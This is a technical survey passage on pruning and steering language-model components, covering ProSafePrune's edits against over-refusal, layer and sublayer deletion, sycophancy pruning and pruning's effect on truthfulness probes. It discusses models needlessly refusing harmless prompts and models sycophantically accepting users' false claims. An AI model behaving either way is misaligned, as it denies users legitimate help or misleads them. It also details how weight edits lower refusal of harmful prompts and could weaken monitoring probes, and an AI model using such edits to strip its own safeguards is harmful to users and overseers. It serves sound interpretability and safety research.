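A direct experiment on refusal supports this account. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) studies changing a model's refusals by adding a vector to its activations. At each step, the experiment ran the model without the vector, saved the attention weights, and reused them in the steered run. Most of the steering effect remained, even though the vector could no longer change which tokens the heads attended to. Blocking the vector's effect on the values, or its direct effect on the MLPs, changed the average rate at which harmful requests succeeded by at least 45 percent.

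Blocking only the vector's direct effect on the values accounted for 73.4 percent of the loss from blocking all changes to them, including those that built up through earlier layers. It also caused a larger loss than blocking the direct effect on the MLPs. The order is the same as in the ProSafePrune table, with V ahead of the MLP and Q and K far behind. Adding a vector isn't the same as pruning a matrix, but the agreement makes it less likely that V came first in that table only because its edit was stronger.

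V and O handle the same content, so their roles don't explain why pruning V worked so much better than pruning O. One possible reason is that V's edit acts on individual tokens before attention mixes them, while O's acts on the mixture. The directions for the two edits were also estimated separately, and those for V may have captured more of the signal. Matching the edits by their effect on the residual stream would help distinguish these explanations.

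Q and K do matter in general. Shihab and colleagues found that editing them did the most damage on three of five benchmarks, including GSM8K. Solving a word problem requires finding the right number in the text, and a head that attends to the wrong position can't retrieve it. Editing the MLP did more damage on BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU-CoT, and Shihab and colleagues don't claim that Q and K matter most overall. They removed different amounts from each group of matrices, so the ranking may partly reflect the size of the edits.

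*Don't Lose Focus* identifies the same risk in steering. Changing the queries redirects attention, which can alter behaviour but also draw attention away from tokens that a task depends on. This loss of attention happened more often as the steering grew stronger. To prevent it, the paper identifies the key directions responsible in each head and keeps the steering away from them.

For ProSafePrune, Q and K are the obvious matrices to leave unpruned. Pruning either one alone gained almost nothing, and damaging them can do harm elsewhere. If the effects add in log-odds, pruning only V, O and the MLP should give the same 73 percent compliance as pruning everything. Compliance well below that would be good evidence that Q and K contribute through an interaction, which pruning each matrix separately couldn't reveal.

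## Deleting whole attention or MLP blocks

Researchers who want smaller and faster models often delete whole blocks, a coarser edit than component pruning. A block is either a full layer or one of its two sublayers. Several models answer multiple-choice questions almost as well after losing a quarter of their attention sublayers. This doesn't necessarily mean that attention does little, or conflict with the finding that V was the most effective single matrix to prune against over-refusal, because deletion tests something different.

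A block adds its output $f(h)$ to the residual stream, and deletion replaces $h+f(h)$ with $h$. Suppose a block adds (3, 1), where the first coordinate helps the model track a sentence's subject and the second promotes refusal. Component pruning can remove the second coordinate and leave (3, 0). Deletion leaves (0, 0), so the model also loses the help with tracking the subject. The next block then receives an input that did not occur in training.

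### Block influence

To find blocks that a model can spare, researchers compare the direction of the residual stream before and after each block. Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, use a standard score called block influence:

$$\text{BI}=1-\text{average of }\cos(h_{\text{in}},h_{\text{out}}).$$

Each block's score is an average over the tokens of a sample text, and the blocks with the lowest scores are deleted first. For example, three blocks might each receive the input (4, 0).

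| Block | Adds | Output | Cosine | Block influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 1) | (4, 1) | 0.970 | 0.030 |
| B | (0, 3) | (4, 3) | 0.800 | 0.200 |
| C | (4, 0) | (8, 0) | 1.000 | 0 |

The score ranks A as more dispensable than B, which seems reasonable. But it ranks C as the most dispensable, even though C doubles the length of the residual stream vector. Later blocks change the direction of this longer vector less, so deleting C would give each of them more weight.

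For small changes, block influence is approximately $\lVert\Delta_\perp\rVert^2/(2\lVert h\rVert^2)$, where $\Delta_\perp$ is the part of the block's contribution perpendicular to the residual stream $h$. Because the length is squared, small contributions score close to zero. A perpendicular contribution one tenth as long as the stream scores 0.005.

*On the Effect of Dropping Layers of Pre-trained Transformer Models* (2020) already proposed dropping layers whose output was very similar to their input. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reported that deleting any single layer except the first hardly raised perplexity.

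Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, deleted many layers at once. They measured the angle between the residual stream before layer $\ell$ and the residual stream $n$ layers later, and removed the $n$ consecutive layers with the smallest angle. They then repaired some of the damage with a little fine-tuning. As they removed more layers, accuracy on MMLU, a set of exam questions, stayed nearly flat and then dropped suddenly to the level of guessing. The drop came after removing 45 to 55 percent of the layers in Llama-2 models, 35 percent in Mistral-7B and about 20 percent in Qwen models. In Llama-2-70B, they could remove up to about half of the 80 layers before the drop.

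Gromov and colleagues also tried deleting the deepest layers except the last one. Without fine-tuning, this worked much worse than choosing layers by angle, but with fine-tuning the two methods worked about equally well. Their most striking results therefore depend partly on retraining, which component pruning avoids.

### Attention sublayers against MLP sublayers

Deleting sublayers instead of full layers reveals a large difference between the two halves. He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Redundancy in Transformers via a Unified Study of Layer Dropping*, deleted eight sublayers of one kind at a time. Tropeano and colleagues quote the resulting average accuracies:

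| Model | Original | Without 8 attention sublayers | Without 8 MLP sublayers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.703 | 0.697 | 0.534 |
| LLaMA | 0.682 | 0.681 | 0.619 |

The larger size of MLPs can't fully explain the gap. In LLaMA-2-7B, an MLP sublayer has twice as many weights as an attention sublayer, but the losses in the LLaMA row differ by a factor of about 60. *Attention Is All You Need but You Don't Need All of It* found a similarly small effect from deleting attention in Llama-2-13B, where removing a third of the attention sublayers lowered average performance by 0.9 percent.

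Models tolerate the deletion of attention sublayers only up to a point. When Tropeano and colleagues deleted 16 of Mistral's 32 attention sublayers, accuracy on BoolQ's yes-or-no questions fell from 83.6 to 50.1 percent.

Saikumar and Varghese (2025), in *Data-Free Pruning of Self-Attention Layers in LLMs*, suggest that training drives the outputs of late attention sublayers towards zero, which would explain why these sublayers are the easiest to delete. In LLaMA-13B, which has 40 layers, they measured the ratio of each attention output's length to that of the stream it joins. The ratio was about 1.4 in the first layer, 0.3 in layers 5 to 16, below 0.15 after layer 22 and 0.08 in the last layer. If the contributions were perpendicular to the stream, a ratio of 0.3 would give a block influence of 0.045, and 0.08 would give 0.003.

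These measurements are better support than the paper's mathematical argument that a cosine of one implies an output of zero. Block C above is a counterexample to that argument.

Saikumar and Varghese also propose ranking attention sublayers from the weights alone, by the size of the product of the Q and K matrices. If the product is small, every token gets a similar attention score, so the head takes a nearly equal average of all the values. They treat such a head as inactive, but their derivation first subtracts the average that all tokens share, and that average can still carry content. For example, if "kill" is one of five tokens, the head passes on about a fifth of its value vector. The ranking still worked well in practice. Removing up to 16 attention sublayers lowered average accuracy by at most 1.5 points in the two LLaMA-13B models they tested.

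### Changes behind a stable accuracy

Tropeano and colleagues deleted up to 16 attention sublayers from each of five models, in order of block influence. They used eight datasets to test whether the pruned models gave the same answers with different confidence or for different reasons.

They measured confidence with the expected calibration error. It sorts the answers into ten groups by the model's confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps:

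$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{b=1}^{10}\frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b-\text{confidence}_b\big|.$$

If a model is 90 percent confident in a group of answers and 80 percent of them are right, that group's gap is 0.1.

They used LIME and Kernel SHAP to estimate how much each word of a prompt contributed to the answer. An explanation is faithful if the words it ranks highest drive the answer. *Comprehensiveness* tests this by deleting the top-ranked 10 to 50 percent of the words and measuring how far the model's confidence falls. A large fall suggests a faithful explanation.

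The results for LLaMA-2-7B on BoolQ show how far these measures can move while accuracy hardly changes.

| Attention sublayers deleted | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, percent | 77.7 | 77.9 | 76.5 | 74.7 | 68.8 |
| Comprehensiveness, LIME | 0.282 | 0.294 | 0.112 | 0.076 | 0.043 |
| Comprehensiveness, Kernel SHAP | 0.118 | 0.145 | 0.096 | 0.059 | 0.030 |
| Calibration error | 0.029 | 0.038 | 0.071 | 0.073 | 0.018 |

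Removing eight sublayers lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points but more than doubled the calibration error. Comprehensiveness fell by 60 percent when measured with LIME. With Kernel SHAP, the fall was 19 percent and not statistically significant, so the size of this effect depends heavily on the explanation method. With 15 sublayers removed, the model was better calibrated than the original, even though it gave far more wrong answers.

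Calibration got worse in 31 of the 40 combinations of model and dataset. The main exceptions were Qwen models on sentiment analysis, where it often improved. Explanations became less faithful in 67 of 80 combinations of model, dataset and explanation method. They still matched the words human annotators had picked about as well as before, so a reader would be unlikely to notice the change.

Tropeano and colleagues acknowledge that part of the loss in faithfulness may be a loss of confidence. Consider a question with two possible answers, where deleting the important words leaves the model undecided. A model's confidence would drop by 0.4 if it started at 0.9, but another's would drop by only 0.1 if it started at 0.6, even if both relied on the same words.

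Accuracy can also stay stable because the model was already guessing. On the sentiment dataset SST-2, which has two possible labels, LLaMA-2-7B scored 49.4 percent before any deletion and between 49.1 and 49.8 percent at all 16 levels.

### Choosing an answer and writing one

In most of these tests, the model chooses from a few given answers. *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares this with tasks in which the model writes the answer itself. It uses Mistral-7B-Instruct for both, and a related model, E5-Mistral, to find relevant documents.

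| Score, percent | Original | Without 8 attention sublayers | Without 8 MLP sublayers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, average of 5 | 69.3 | 69.8 | 64.3 |
| Generation, average of 5 | 22.3 | 13.2 | 0.8 |
| GSM8K alone (generation) | 48.4 | 36.2 | 0.0 |
| Document retrieval, average of 13 | 58.9 | 53.4 | 56.8 |

Deleting attention sublayers left multiple-choice performance intact but lowered the model's GSM8K score by a quarter. With eight MLPs deleted, the model still did fairly well on multiple choice but could barely generate a correct answer. On retrieval, deleting attention did more harm than deleting MLPs, lowering the score by 5.5 points rather than 2.1. This makes sense if representing a long document depends on attention moving information between its tokens.

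The multiple-choice row also conflicts with earlier evidence on MLPs. In that row, deleting eight MLPs lowered Mistral's MMLU score only from 62.1 to 59.1 percent, whereas Tropeano and colleagues cite a test in which deleting four lowered it from over 60 to under 30 percent. The two tests may have used different versions of the model or deleted different MLPs. In either case, the number of MLPs deleted is not enough to predict the damage.

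Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct still correctly answered a simple question about the number of hair clips sold in two months after four attention or four MLP sublayers were deleted, but its answers collapsed when eight of either were deleted. Without eight attention sublayers, it began a sentence and then produced long strings of digits. Without eight MLP sublayers, it repeated "your and your".

He et al. attribute the difference to the softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. If the scores of three words change from (10, 9, 0) to (9, 10, 0), the cosine similarity between the two score vectors is 0.994. But the probability of the first word falls from 73 to 27 percent, and the cosine similarity between the two sets of probabilities is only 0.65. When they pruned one block at a time in Qwen, the internal vectors and scores stayed similar to the original model's, but the probabilities often changed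 a lot.

This can matter when a model samples its words at random. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the softmax never changes which word has the highest score, so a model that always picks the top word writes the same text with or without the softmax.

The second part of the explanation is more general. A model writes an answer one word at a time, and each word becomes part of the input for the next. If each word has an independent 1 percent chance of a fatal error, a one-word answer has a 99 percent chance of avoiding one, while a 100-word answer has only a 37 percent chance.

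The effect of deleting layers seems to depend on the kind of computation a task requires as well as the length of the answer. Gromov and colleagues found that Llama-2-70B stayed robust to layer deletion on MMLU when it wrote out its reasoning before answering. But any amount of deletion lowered its score on HellaSwag, where it only has to choose the best continuation of a text. They concluded that the deeper layers matter more for reasoning than for recalling knowledge.

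### Why a method for reasoning models keeps attention

Reasoning models write long chains of steps before they answer, so they are a severe test of deletion. Lim, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Structured Pruning for Reasoning Language Models via Attention-Preserving MLP Trimming*, removed about 1.5 billion weights from Qwen3-14B in several ways. Trimming deletes some of a sublayer's internal units but keeps the sublayer. AIME is a mathematics competition, and GPQA-Diamond is a set of difficult science questions.

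| Edit | AIME 2025, percent | GPQA-Diamond, percent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.2 | 62.3 |
| Delete attention sublayers | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| Trim attention | 0.0 | 1.3 |
| Delete MLP sublayers | 0.0 | 17.5 |
| Trim attention and MLPs | 43.3 | 53.2 |
| Trim MLPs only | 62.2 | 55.4 |

The Qwen3-14B comparison removes the same number of weights from attention as from MLPs, whereas the Mistral experiment removed eight sublayers of each type, so attention can look indispensable in the first and nearly superfluous in the second without contradiction. An attention sublayer of Qwen3-14B has about 63 million weights and an MLP about 267 million. Removing 1.5 billion weights therefore takes about 24 of the 40 attention sublayers, but only about six MLPs. Removing any one attention sublayer can do little harm even if attention is a poor place to make large savings.

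The resulting method, LayerTrim, uses block influence to choose layers but deletes none of them. To save as many weights as seven full layers contain, it selects the 14 layers with the lowest scores and trims only their MLPs. It estimates each neuron's importance as

$$s_j=\text{average of }\phi_j^2\times\lVert w_j\rVert^2,$$

where $\phi_j$ is the neuron's value and $w_j$ its column in the down matrix. This is the average squared length of what the neuron adds to the stream. LayerTrim keeps the top 38 percent of neurons, which in Qwen3-14B accounted for 89 percent of the total importance.

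The trimmed model averaged 68.3 percent over five benchmarks, compared with 76.7 for the original. Deleting seven whole layers chosen by block influence gave an average of 6.2 percent, with no correct answers on either of two AIME sets. Block influence was still useful for choosing which layers to trim, since trimming 14 random layers instead lowered the average over AIME 2025 and GPQA-Diamond from 57.1 to 48.2 percent. A low block influence score can therefore identify a layer that is good to trim, even if the model performs badly when the whole layer is deleted.

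### A redundant block can still control a behaviour

How redundant a block seems depends on the text used to measure it. *ElastiFormer* (2024) removed random attention heads and MLPs from Gemma-2-2B and found that loss grew differently on mathematics and code. Tropeano and colleagues calculated block influence from eight passages of ordinary web text, which probably contained few requests that a model should refuse.

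Suppose block A from the first example adds (0, 1) to the stream at every token. Block D adds (0, 3), but only in alarming prompts, which are 1 percent of the sample. D's block influence is 0.2 on those prompts and zero elsewhere, so it averages 0.002, compared with 0.030 for A, and D would rank first for deletion. General benchmarks would show no loss, yet the model might stop refusing harmful requests. Measuring block influence on alarming prompts would show that D is active, but the score couldn't distinguish a block that promotes refusal from one that encodes the topic.

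A small contribution can also be decisive if later layers are sensitive to its direction. In LLaMA-2-13B, ProSafePrune edits layers 18 to 25, counting from 0. In Saikumar and Varghese's measurements of LLaMA-13B, which has the same number of layers, attention adds less than 15 percent of the stream's length in about half of that range. The published results don't show whether these small attention outputs contribute to refusal or whether the edit works in those layers mainly through the MLPs.

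The deletion results rank blocks by how little capability a model loses without them, and even that order changes between multiple choice, retrieval and reasoning. They don't rank matrices for behaviour edits, which need a place where pruning changes the unwanted behaviour a lot and other abilities little. Deleting attention also removes Q, K, V and O together, so it can't show which of them matters.

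## What pruning costs in capability and safety

Component pruning leaves every block in place and changes each matrix only slightly, so it should have smaller side effects than deleting blocks. Chen and colleagues argue that ProSafePrune has almost none. They prove a limit on how much weight the edit can remove and report scores showing that general abilities hold steady or improve, but neither the proof nor the scores can rule out substantial damage.

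### A limit on the removed weight

The edit subtracts $\lambda\Omega W$ from a weight matrix $W$. The proof limits the squared size of $\Omega W$ as a share of the squared size of $W$. Neither a projector nor its complement can lengthen a vector, so multiplying by $\Omega$ can't either, and the largest singular value of $\Omega W$ is at most that of $W$, called $\sigma_1$. Because $\Pi_p$ keeps only $r$ directions, $\Omega W$ has at most $r$ nonzero singular values. The squared size of a matrix is the sum of its squared singular values, so

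$$\frac{\lVert\Omega W\rVert_F^2}{\lVert W\rVert_F^2}\;\le\;\frac{r\,\sigma_1^2}{\lVert W\rVert_F^2}\;=\;\frac{r}{\operatorname{sr}(W)},$$

where $\operatorname{sr}(W)$ is the stable rank.

The average stable rank in LLaMA-2-7B is 237, so removing 16 directions removes at most 16/237, or 6.7 percent, of the squared size of the edited weights. For the other four models that Chen and colleagues list, the limit is between 5.3 and 7.6 percent. The LLaMA-2-7B edit uses $\lambda=0.9$, which lowers the limit to 5.5 percent, and changes only four of 32 layers. If all layers have about the same squared size, the edit removes less than 1 percent of the model's total.

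The published limits are looser than they look because they are calculated from average stable ranks. If one matrix had a stable rank of 24 and another had 450, the average would be 237, but their separate limits would be 67 and 3.6 percent, which average 35 percent. Squaring also makes the change look smaller, since 6.7 percent of the squared size corresponds to 26 percent of the size.

A more basic problem is that the limit treats all inputs alike. The share of squared weight removed would equal the share of squared output removed on average if inputs came equally often from every direction, but a model's inputs are more common in some directions than others. In the example matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), dropping the smaller piece removes 10 percent of the squared size but the entire output for the input (1, −1). ProSafePrune takes its directions from outputs for real prompts, so on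 similar prompts it may remove a larger share of the output than of the weights.

Experiments confirm that the size of an edit poorly predicts the damage it does. When Shihab and colleagues deleted the largest directions from Q and K in Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on GSM8K fell about ten times as far as it did after random edits of the same size. Across 20 combinations of model and benchmark, their edit left between 42.1 and 89.2 percent of the original score. Those edits removed far more squared weight than ProSafePrune does, so they don't show what a 6 percent edit would do. But *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that zeroing a single well-chosen weight can leave a model with billions of weights unable to write coherent text.

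### General benchmarks after the edit

Chen and colleagues tested general abilities on 280 questions from MMLU, 200 from CommonsenseQA and 200 from GSM8K. The table shows accuracy in percent before and after pruning. The last column is the net change in correct answers across all 680 questions, calculated from these scores.

| Model | MMLU | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
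| LLaMA-2-7B | 37.1 → 39.6 | 49.0 → 53.0 | 23.0 → 25.5 | +20 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 50.0 → 49.6 | 56.5 → 64.0 | 31.5 → 31.5 | +14 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 60.0 → 61.1 | 74.0 → 75.0 | 68.0 → 70.5 | +10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82.8 → 81.0 | 81.0 → 81.0 | 89.5 → 87.5 | −9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 85.7 → 86.8 | 85.5 → 85.5 | 94.5 → 94.0 | +2 |

After pruning, LLaMA-2-7B answered seven, eight and five more questions correctly on the three benchmarks. If we treat the scores before and after as independent, each gain is smaller than one standard error (4 to 5 points). The three LLaMA models together gained 44 correct answers out of 2,040, about 1.4 standard errors. The original and pruned models presumably answered the same questions, which makes the comparison more precise than these standard errors suggest. A small real gain in the LLaMA models is therefore plausible, though no single score establishes it.

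Samples of this size can't rule out a loss either. Qwen2.5-7B's MMLU score fell by 1.8 points with a standard error of about 3.2, so the result is compatible with anything from a loss of 8 points to a gain of 5. Chen and colleagues' conclusion that pruning doesn't significantly reduce the Qwen models' abilities fits the scores, but the test could easily miss a loss that would matter to a developer. Using all 1,319 GSM8K test problems instead of 200 would reduce the standard error of the GSM8K comparison from 3.2 to 1.2 points.

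### The alignment-tax explanation

An alignment tax is a loss of general ability caused by safety training. Chen and colleagues suggest that LLaMA-2-7B improved because pruning reduced this tax. They propose that safety training made the model too likely to begin any answer with refusal words, which left less probability for useful ones. The last layers of Qwen2.5-7B, unlike those of LLaMA-2-7B, gave refusal words almost no probability on CommonsenseQA. This would explain why pruning improved the LLaMA models but not the Qwen models.

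The measurement is ambiguous, however, because the list of refusal words includes "I", which also begins ordinary answers such as "I think". The two models also differ in much more than safety training, so the comparison is weak evidence.

The gains could come simply from fewer refusals. MMLU includes questions on subjects such as computer security, and a model that refuses one of them gets it wrong. If the original LLaMA-2-7B refused seven such questions that it could have answered, answering them would account for the whole gain on MMLU. That would still be an alignment tax, but it would not mean that safety training had impaired the model's reasoning. Chen and colleagues don't report how often the models refused questions on these benchmarks.

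They tested the explanation by measuring general abilities again after training the pruned model to refuse pseudo-harmful prompts. For comparison, the first row gives the probes' average predictions from the earlier section.

| LLaMA-2-7B, percent | Original | Pruned | Pruned, then trained to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted harm | 68.1 | 49.3 | 70.9 |
| MMLU | 37.1 | 39.6 | 36.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | 49.0 | 53.0 | 52.5 |
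| GSM8K | 23.0 | 25.5 | 22.0 |

Scores on MMLU and GSM8K fell slightly below their original levels, as the explanation predicts. On CommonsenseQA, the model lost only one correct answer out of 200 and kept almost all of its gain, even though the predicted harm was now higher than in the original model. This result fits the explanation poorly, because CommonsenseQA had shown the largest gain and was where Chen and colleagues had measured the refusal words.

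The drops of nine and seven answers on the other two benchmarks may also be unrelated to how the model encodes harm. Training a model on short refusals could make it worse at writing out long solutions. One could check this by training a second copy on the same prompts with helpful answers and seeing whether its scores also fell. Chen and colleagues describe the result as a correlation, and the experiment doesn't support a stronger claim.

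### How much safety the extra compliance costs

Across both harmful benchmarks, the seven models in the main experiment answered 80 of 2,100 harmful prompts after pruning, up from 50 before. This is a 60 percent increase from a low starting point, but each model's safety scores fell by only a few points, and Chen and colleagues call the loss negligible.

The strength $\lambda$ controls how much safety a developer gives up. These results are for Qwen2.5-14B, and the tradeoff score is calculated from the two benchmarks shown.

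| $\lambda$ | OR-Bench compliance | JailbreakBench safety | Tradeoff score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no edit) | 86.0 | 92 | 89.0 |
| 0.6 | 93.0 | 88 | 90.5 |
| 1 | 95.5 | 85 | 90.3 |

At full strength, the edit removed two thirds of the needless refusals but nearly doubled the number of harmful answers. The tradeoff score barely changed, so a developer who looked only at that score would miss both effects. The model gained 1.75 points of compliance for each point of safety it lost up to $\lambda=0.6$, but only 0.8 points beyond that. The 0.8 figure is very uncertain because it is based on three additional harmful answers out of 100.

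In the bell-curve model used earlier for $d'$, the full-strength edit moved pseudo-harmful prompts, its intended target, 0.62 standard deviations towards compliance. It also moved harmful prompts 0.37 standard deviations in the same direction, 60 percent as far.

Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends partly on what users ask the model. The full-strength edit produces 1.4 additional helpful answers for every additional harmful one if harmless but alarming requests are as common as harmful ones, and about 14 if they are ten times as common.

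Testing with plain requests may also understate how much pruning reduces safety. Chen and colleagues chose AdvBench and JailbreakBench to test resistance to attacks, but they don't describe putting the requests into jailbreak prompts. If a jailbreak lowered every danger score by one standard deviation, Qwen2.5-14B in the bell-curve model would refuse 66 percent of harmful prompts before the edit and 51 percent after it. The edit would lower the refusal rate by 14 points under attack, compared with 7 on plain requests.

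A less selective edit that left out the pseudo-harmful factor made LLaMA-2-7B answer many more harmful prompts. Wei and colleagues found that safety behaviour depends on a small part of a model's weights, so an edit can seriously damage that behaviour without changing much else.

### Pruning against sycophancy

The most thorough search for harmful side effects comes from *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026), which studied a different behaviour, factual sycophancy, in which a model accepts a false claim because the user seems to believe it. Shapira et al. suspected that this behaviour is part of a useful ability called in-context updating, which means revising an answer in the light of information supplied in the conversation. If so, removing the sycophancy might damage that ability.

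Shapira and colleagues' tests of four frontier models supported the suspicion. When a user suggested an answer to a question, Claude Opus 5 adopted it in 21 percent of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 78 percent. When the suggestion came from a trustworthy source such as a textbook, the rates were 27 and 98 percent. Half of the suggestions were correct, so the less sycophantic model was also less responsive to good evidence. But Opus 5 may simply be less likely to change its first answer for any reason. To find out whether the two behaviours share a mechanism, the researchers pruned two open models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

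They zeroed individual weights instead of removing low-rank components. To choose the weights, they estimated how much zeroing each weight $w$ would change the loss $\ell$, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a certain response:

$$\ell(w\to 0)-\ell\;\approx\;-w\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w}.$$

The estimate is the slope of the loss times the change in the weight, $-w$. If a weight is 0.5 and the slope is −0.2, the estimate is 0.1, so zeroing the weight should make the response about 10 percent less likely.

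Shapira and colleagues gave each weight two scores. The pruning score is the average of this estimate over 512 sycophantic responses. To collect them, they took questions from CommonsenseQA and ARC-Challenge that the models answered correctly, had a user suggest a wrong option or doubt the right one, and kept the cases in which the model gave in. The preservation score is the average *absolute* value of the estimate over 512 other examples, half of them general instructions and half questions without pressure. The absolute value prevents opposite effects from cancelling. A weight that raises the loss by 0.3 on one example and lowers it by 0.3 on another matters for both, but its plain average would be zero.

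In every attention and MLP matrix, they protected the 0.005 percent of weights with the highest preservation scores and ranked the rest by pruning score. They then zeroed the 1,000 weights with the highest percentile ranks across the whole model, about one weight in ten million. Because they ranked weights within each matrix, the method removes roughly the same fraction from every matrix, so it can't show which layers or matrices matter most for sycophancy.

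Estimating each weight's effect separately has the same weakness as adding up separate edits to V, O and the MLP. When many weights go to zero together, the change in loss also includes interactions:

$$\Delta\ell\;\approx\;-\sum_{w} w\,\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial w}\;+\;\frac12\sum_{w,v} wv\,\frac{\partial^2\ell}{\partial w\,\partial v}.$$

The scores cover only the first sum, so two weights that do the same job may each score low and still have a large joint effect. Shapira and colleagues therefore used the scores only to choose weights and drew their conclusions from how the pruned models behaved.

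The table shows the percentage of questions on which each model gave in to the user before and after pruning. The new dataset, OpenBookQA, is another set of science questions.

| Kind of pressure | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Wordings used to choose the weights | 57.4 → 37.5 | 51.3 → 29.4 |
| Same wordings, new dataset | 58.9 → 39.0 | 52.4 → 31.7 |
| User hopes for a certain answer | 57.7 → 38.7 | 73.6 → 36.0 |
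| User objects after the model has answered | 84.7 → 48.6 | 38.1 → 14.8 |
| User gives an argument | 89.7 → 55.4 | 72.1 → 45.5 |

The edit removed between a third and three fifths of the sycophantic answers, including under kinds of pressure not used to choose the weights. As a control, Shapira and colleagues zeroed 1,000 random weights of similar size in the same matrices, which changed none of these figures by more than half a point.

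### The loss of useful updating

Shapira and colleagues then tested how the pruned models responded to correct information. The next table shows how far, in log-odds, a claim moved the model towards the claimed answer. They tested correct claims on questions the model had got wrong and false claims on questions it had got right.

| Claim | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| False, from the user | 5.59 → 3.63 | 16.37 → 9.42 |
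| Correct, from the user | 5.91 → 2.95 | 19.06 → 13.29 |
| False, from a reliable source | 6.49 → 3.88 | 24.97 → 15.91 |
| Correct, from a reliable source | 6.14 → 2.86 | 24.86 → 18.72 |

In Llama, the edit weakened useful updating more than sycophancy. It reduced the effect of a user's false claims by 35 percent and the effect of a reliable source's correct claims by 53 percent. If Llama initially gave the correct answer a probability of 1 percent, a reliable source's correct claim would raise that to 82 percent before the edit (a log-odds shift of 6.14) but to only 15 percent after it (a shift of 2.86). The edit was somewhat more selective in Qwen, where it reduced the effect of false claims by 42 percent and the effect of correct claims by 25 percent.

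General benchmarks showed little of this. Llama's MMLU score went from 57.0 to 57.7 percent, and its largest loss on any of 12 tasks was 3.2 points. Both models could still learn from examples in the prompt. Shapira and colleagues replaced the labels of a classification task with meaningless words such as "foo" and "bar", so the models had to infer their meaning from a few labelled examples. Accuracy on one such task went from 90 to 88 percent in Llama and from 62 to 68 percent in Qwen, with 100 questions each. The edit weakened the models' response to claims about the answer without removing their general ability to use the prompt.

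Qwen lost some general ability. Its MMLU score fell from 67.9 to 64.3 percent, and its score on a programming test fell from 40.9 to 37.2 percent. After random pruning, the scores were 67.5 and 41.5 percent. Shapira and colleagues describe general capabilities as largely preserved, which is reasonable for most of the tasks, but a 3.6-point drop on MMLU is too large to ignore if it can be replicated.

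The alternatives to pruning also had drawbacks. A system prompt that told Llama to avoid being overly agreeable cut sycophancy from 57.4 to 21.8 percent under the original wordings, much further than pruning did, but it lowered the MMLU score from 57.0 to 35.9 percent. Adding a vector to Llama's activations barely reduced sycophancy and lowered accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, from 62.4 to 21.6 percent.

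Shapira and colleagues checked whether the two behaviours depend on the same weights by repeating the selection using only claims from reliable sources, with no user opinion in any prompt. Of the 1,000 weights selected, 38.8 percent in Llama and 30.2 percent in Qwen were also selected for sycophancy. Two random sets of 1,000 weights from models of this size would almost never share even one. Selecting weights for factual recall gave an overlap of 1 percent or less, so the shared weights aren't just the ones needed to answer questions. Repeating the sycophancy selection with new examples reproduced 85 percent of the weights in Llama and 70 percent in Qwen, which is about the highest overlap one could expect in practice.

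The overlap is therefore substantial, but more than half of the selected weights differ, which leaves open whether a better method could reduce sycophancy and keep useful updating. The edit also did not reduce every behaviour that people call sycophancy. Excessive praise for a user's work stayed about the same in Llama and rose slightly in Qwen.

Pruning to reduce over-refusal might do similar hidden damage, because some of the weights behind needless refusals may also help the model decline for good reasons. Chen and colleagues tested whether the edited model still refuses harmful requests, the most important case, but not whether it still tells users when a request is unclear or beyond its abilities.

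### Damage that standard scores miss

Calibration can deteriorate after block deletion while accuracy stays the same, and other properties can also change unnoticed. In *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) examined the internals of GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model. Earlier research had identified 26 attention heads that help the model complete sentences in which one person hands something to another. The correct next word is the recipient's name, and some of these heads, called name movers, copy it into the output.

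Each experiment removed either attention heads or MLP neurons, chosen by size or at random. The table shows three of the results. Perplexity is measured on simple stories, and accuracy is the share of 300 sentences in which the model preferred the right name to the wrong one.

| Edit | Perplexity | Accuracy, percent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5 | 94.8 |
| Remove 30 percent of heads at random | 140.1 | 36.4 |
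| Remove 30 percent of neurons by size | 74.6 | 17.7 |

The model with missing neurons had lower perplexity than the other pruned model, yet it chose the wrong name far more often. It chose the right name only 17.7 percent of the time, while guessing would give 50 percent, so its errors were systematic. All 26 heads were still in place, but one name mover now put 65 percent of its attention on the wrong name and 5 percent on the right one. This head still copied a name, but the edited MLPs had changed the information it uses to find the right one.

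Faumi and Sumanathilaka attribute the reversal to the loss of the largest neurons, but according to their description of the method, they removed the smallest. Whatever the cause, the attention measurements show that the heads attended to the wrong place.

Accuracy on the task collapsed and perplexity rose more than sixfold, so the damage was visible in the scores. But neither comparing perplexity nor confirming that the important heads survived identified the model with the worst error. ProSafePrune makes much smaller changes to a much larger model, so we can infer little about it from the size of this effect. The same mechanism could still apply, because editing an MLP changes the input to every later attention head.

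Pruning can also weaken tools for monitoring a model. In *Pruning Weights but Not Truth*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained small classifiers to tell from a model's activations whether a statement such as "The moon orbits around the Earth" is true. They then zeroed half of the weights in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Wanda, a common compression method. Wanda scores each weight by its absolute value times the overall size of its input, and removes the lowest-scoring weights.

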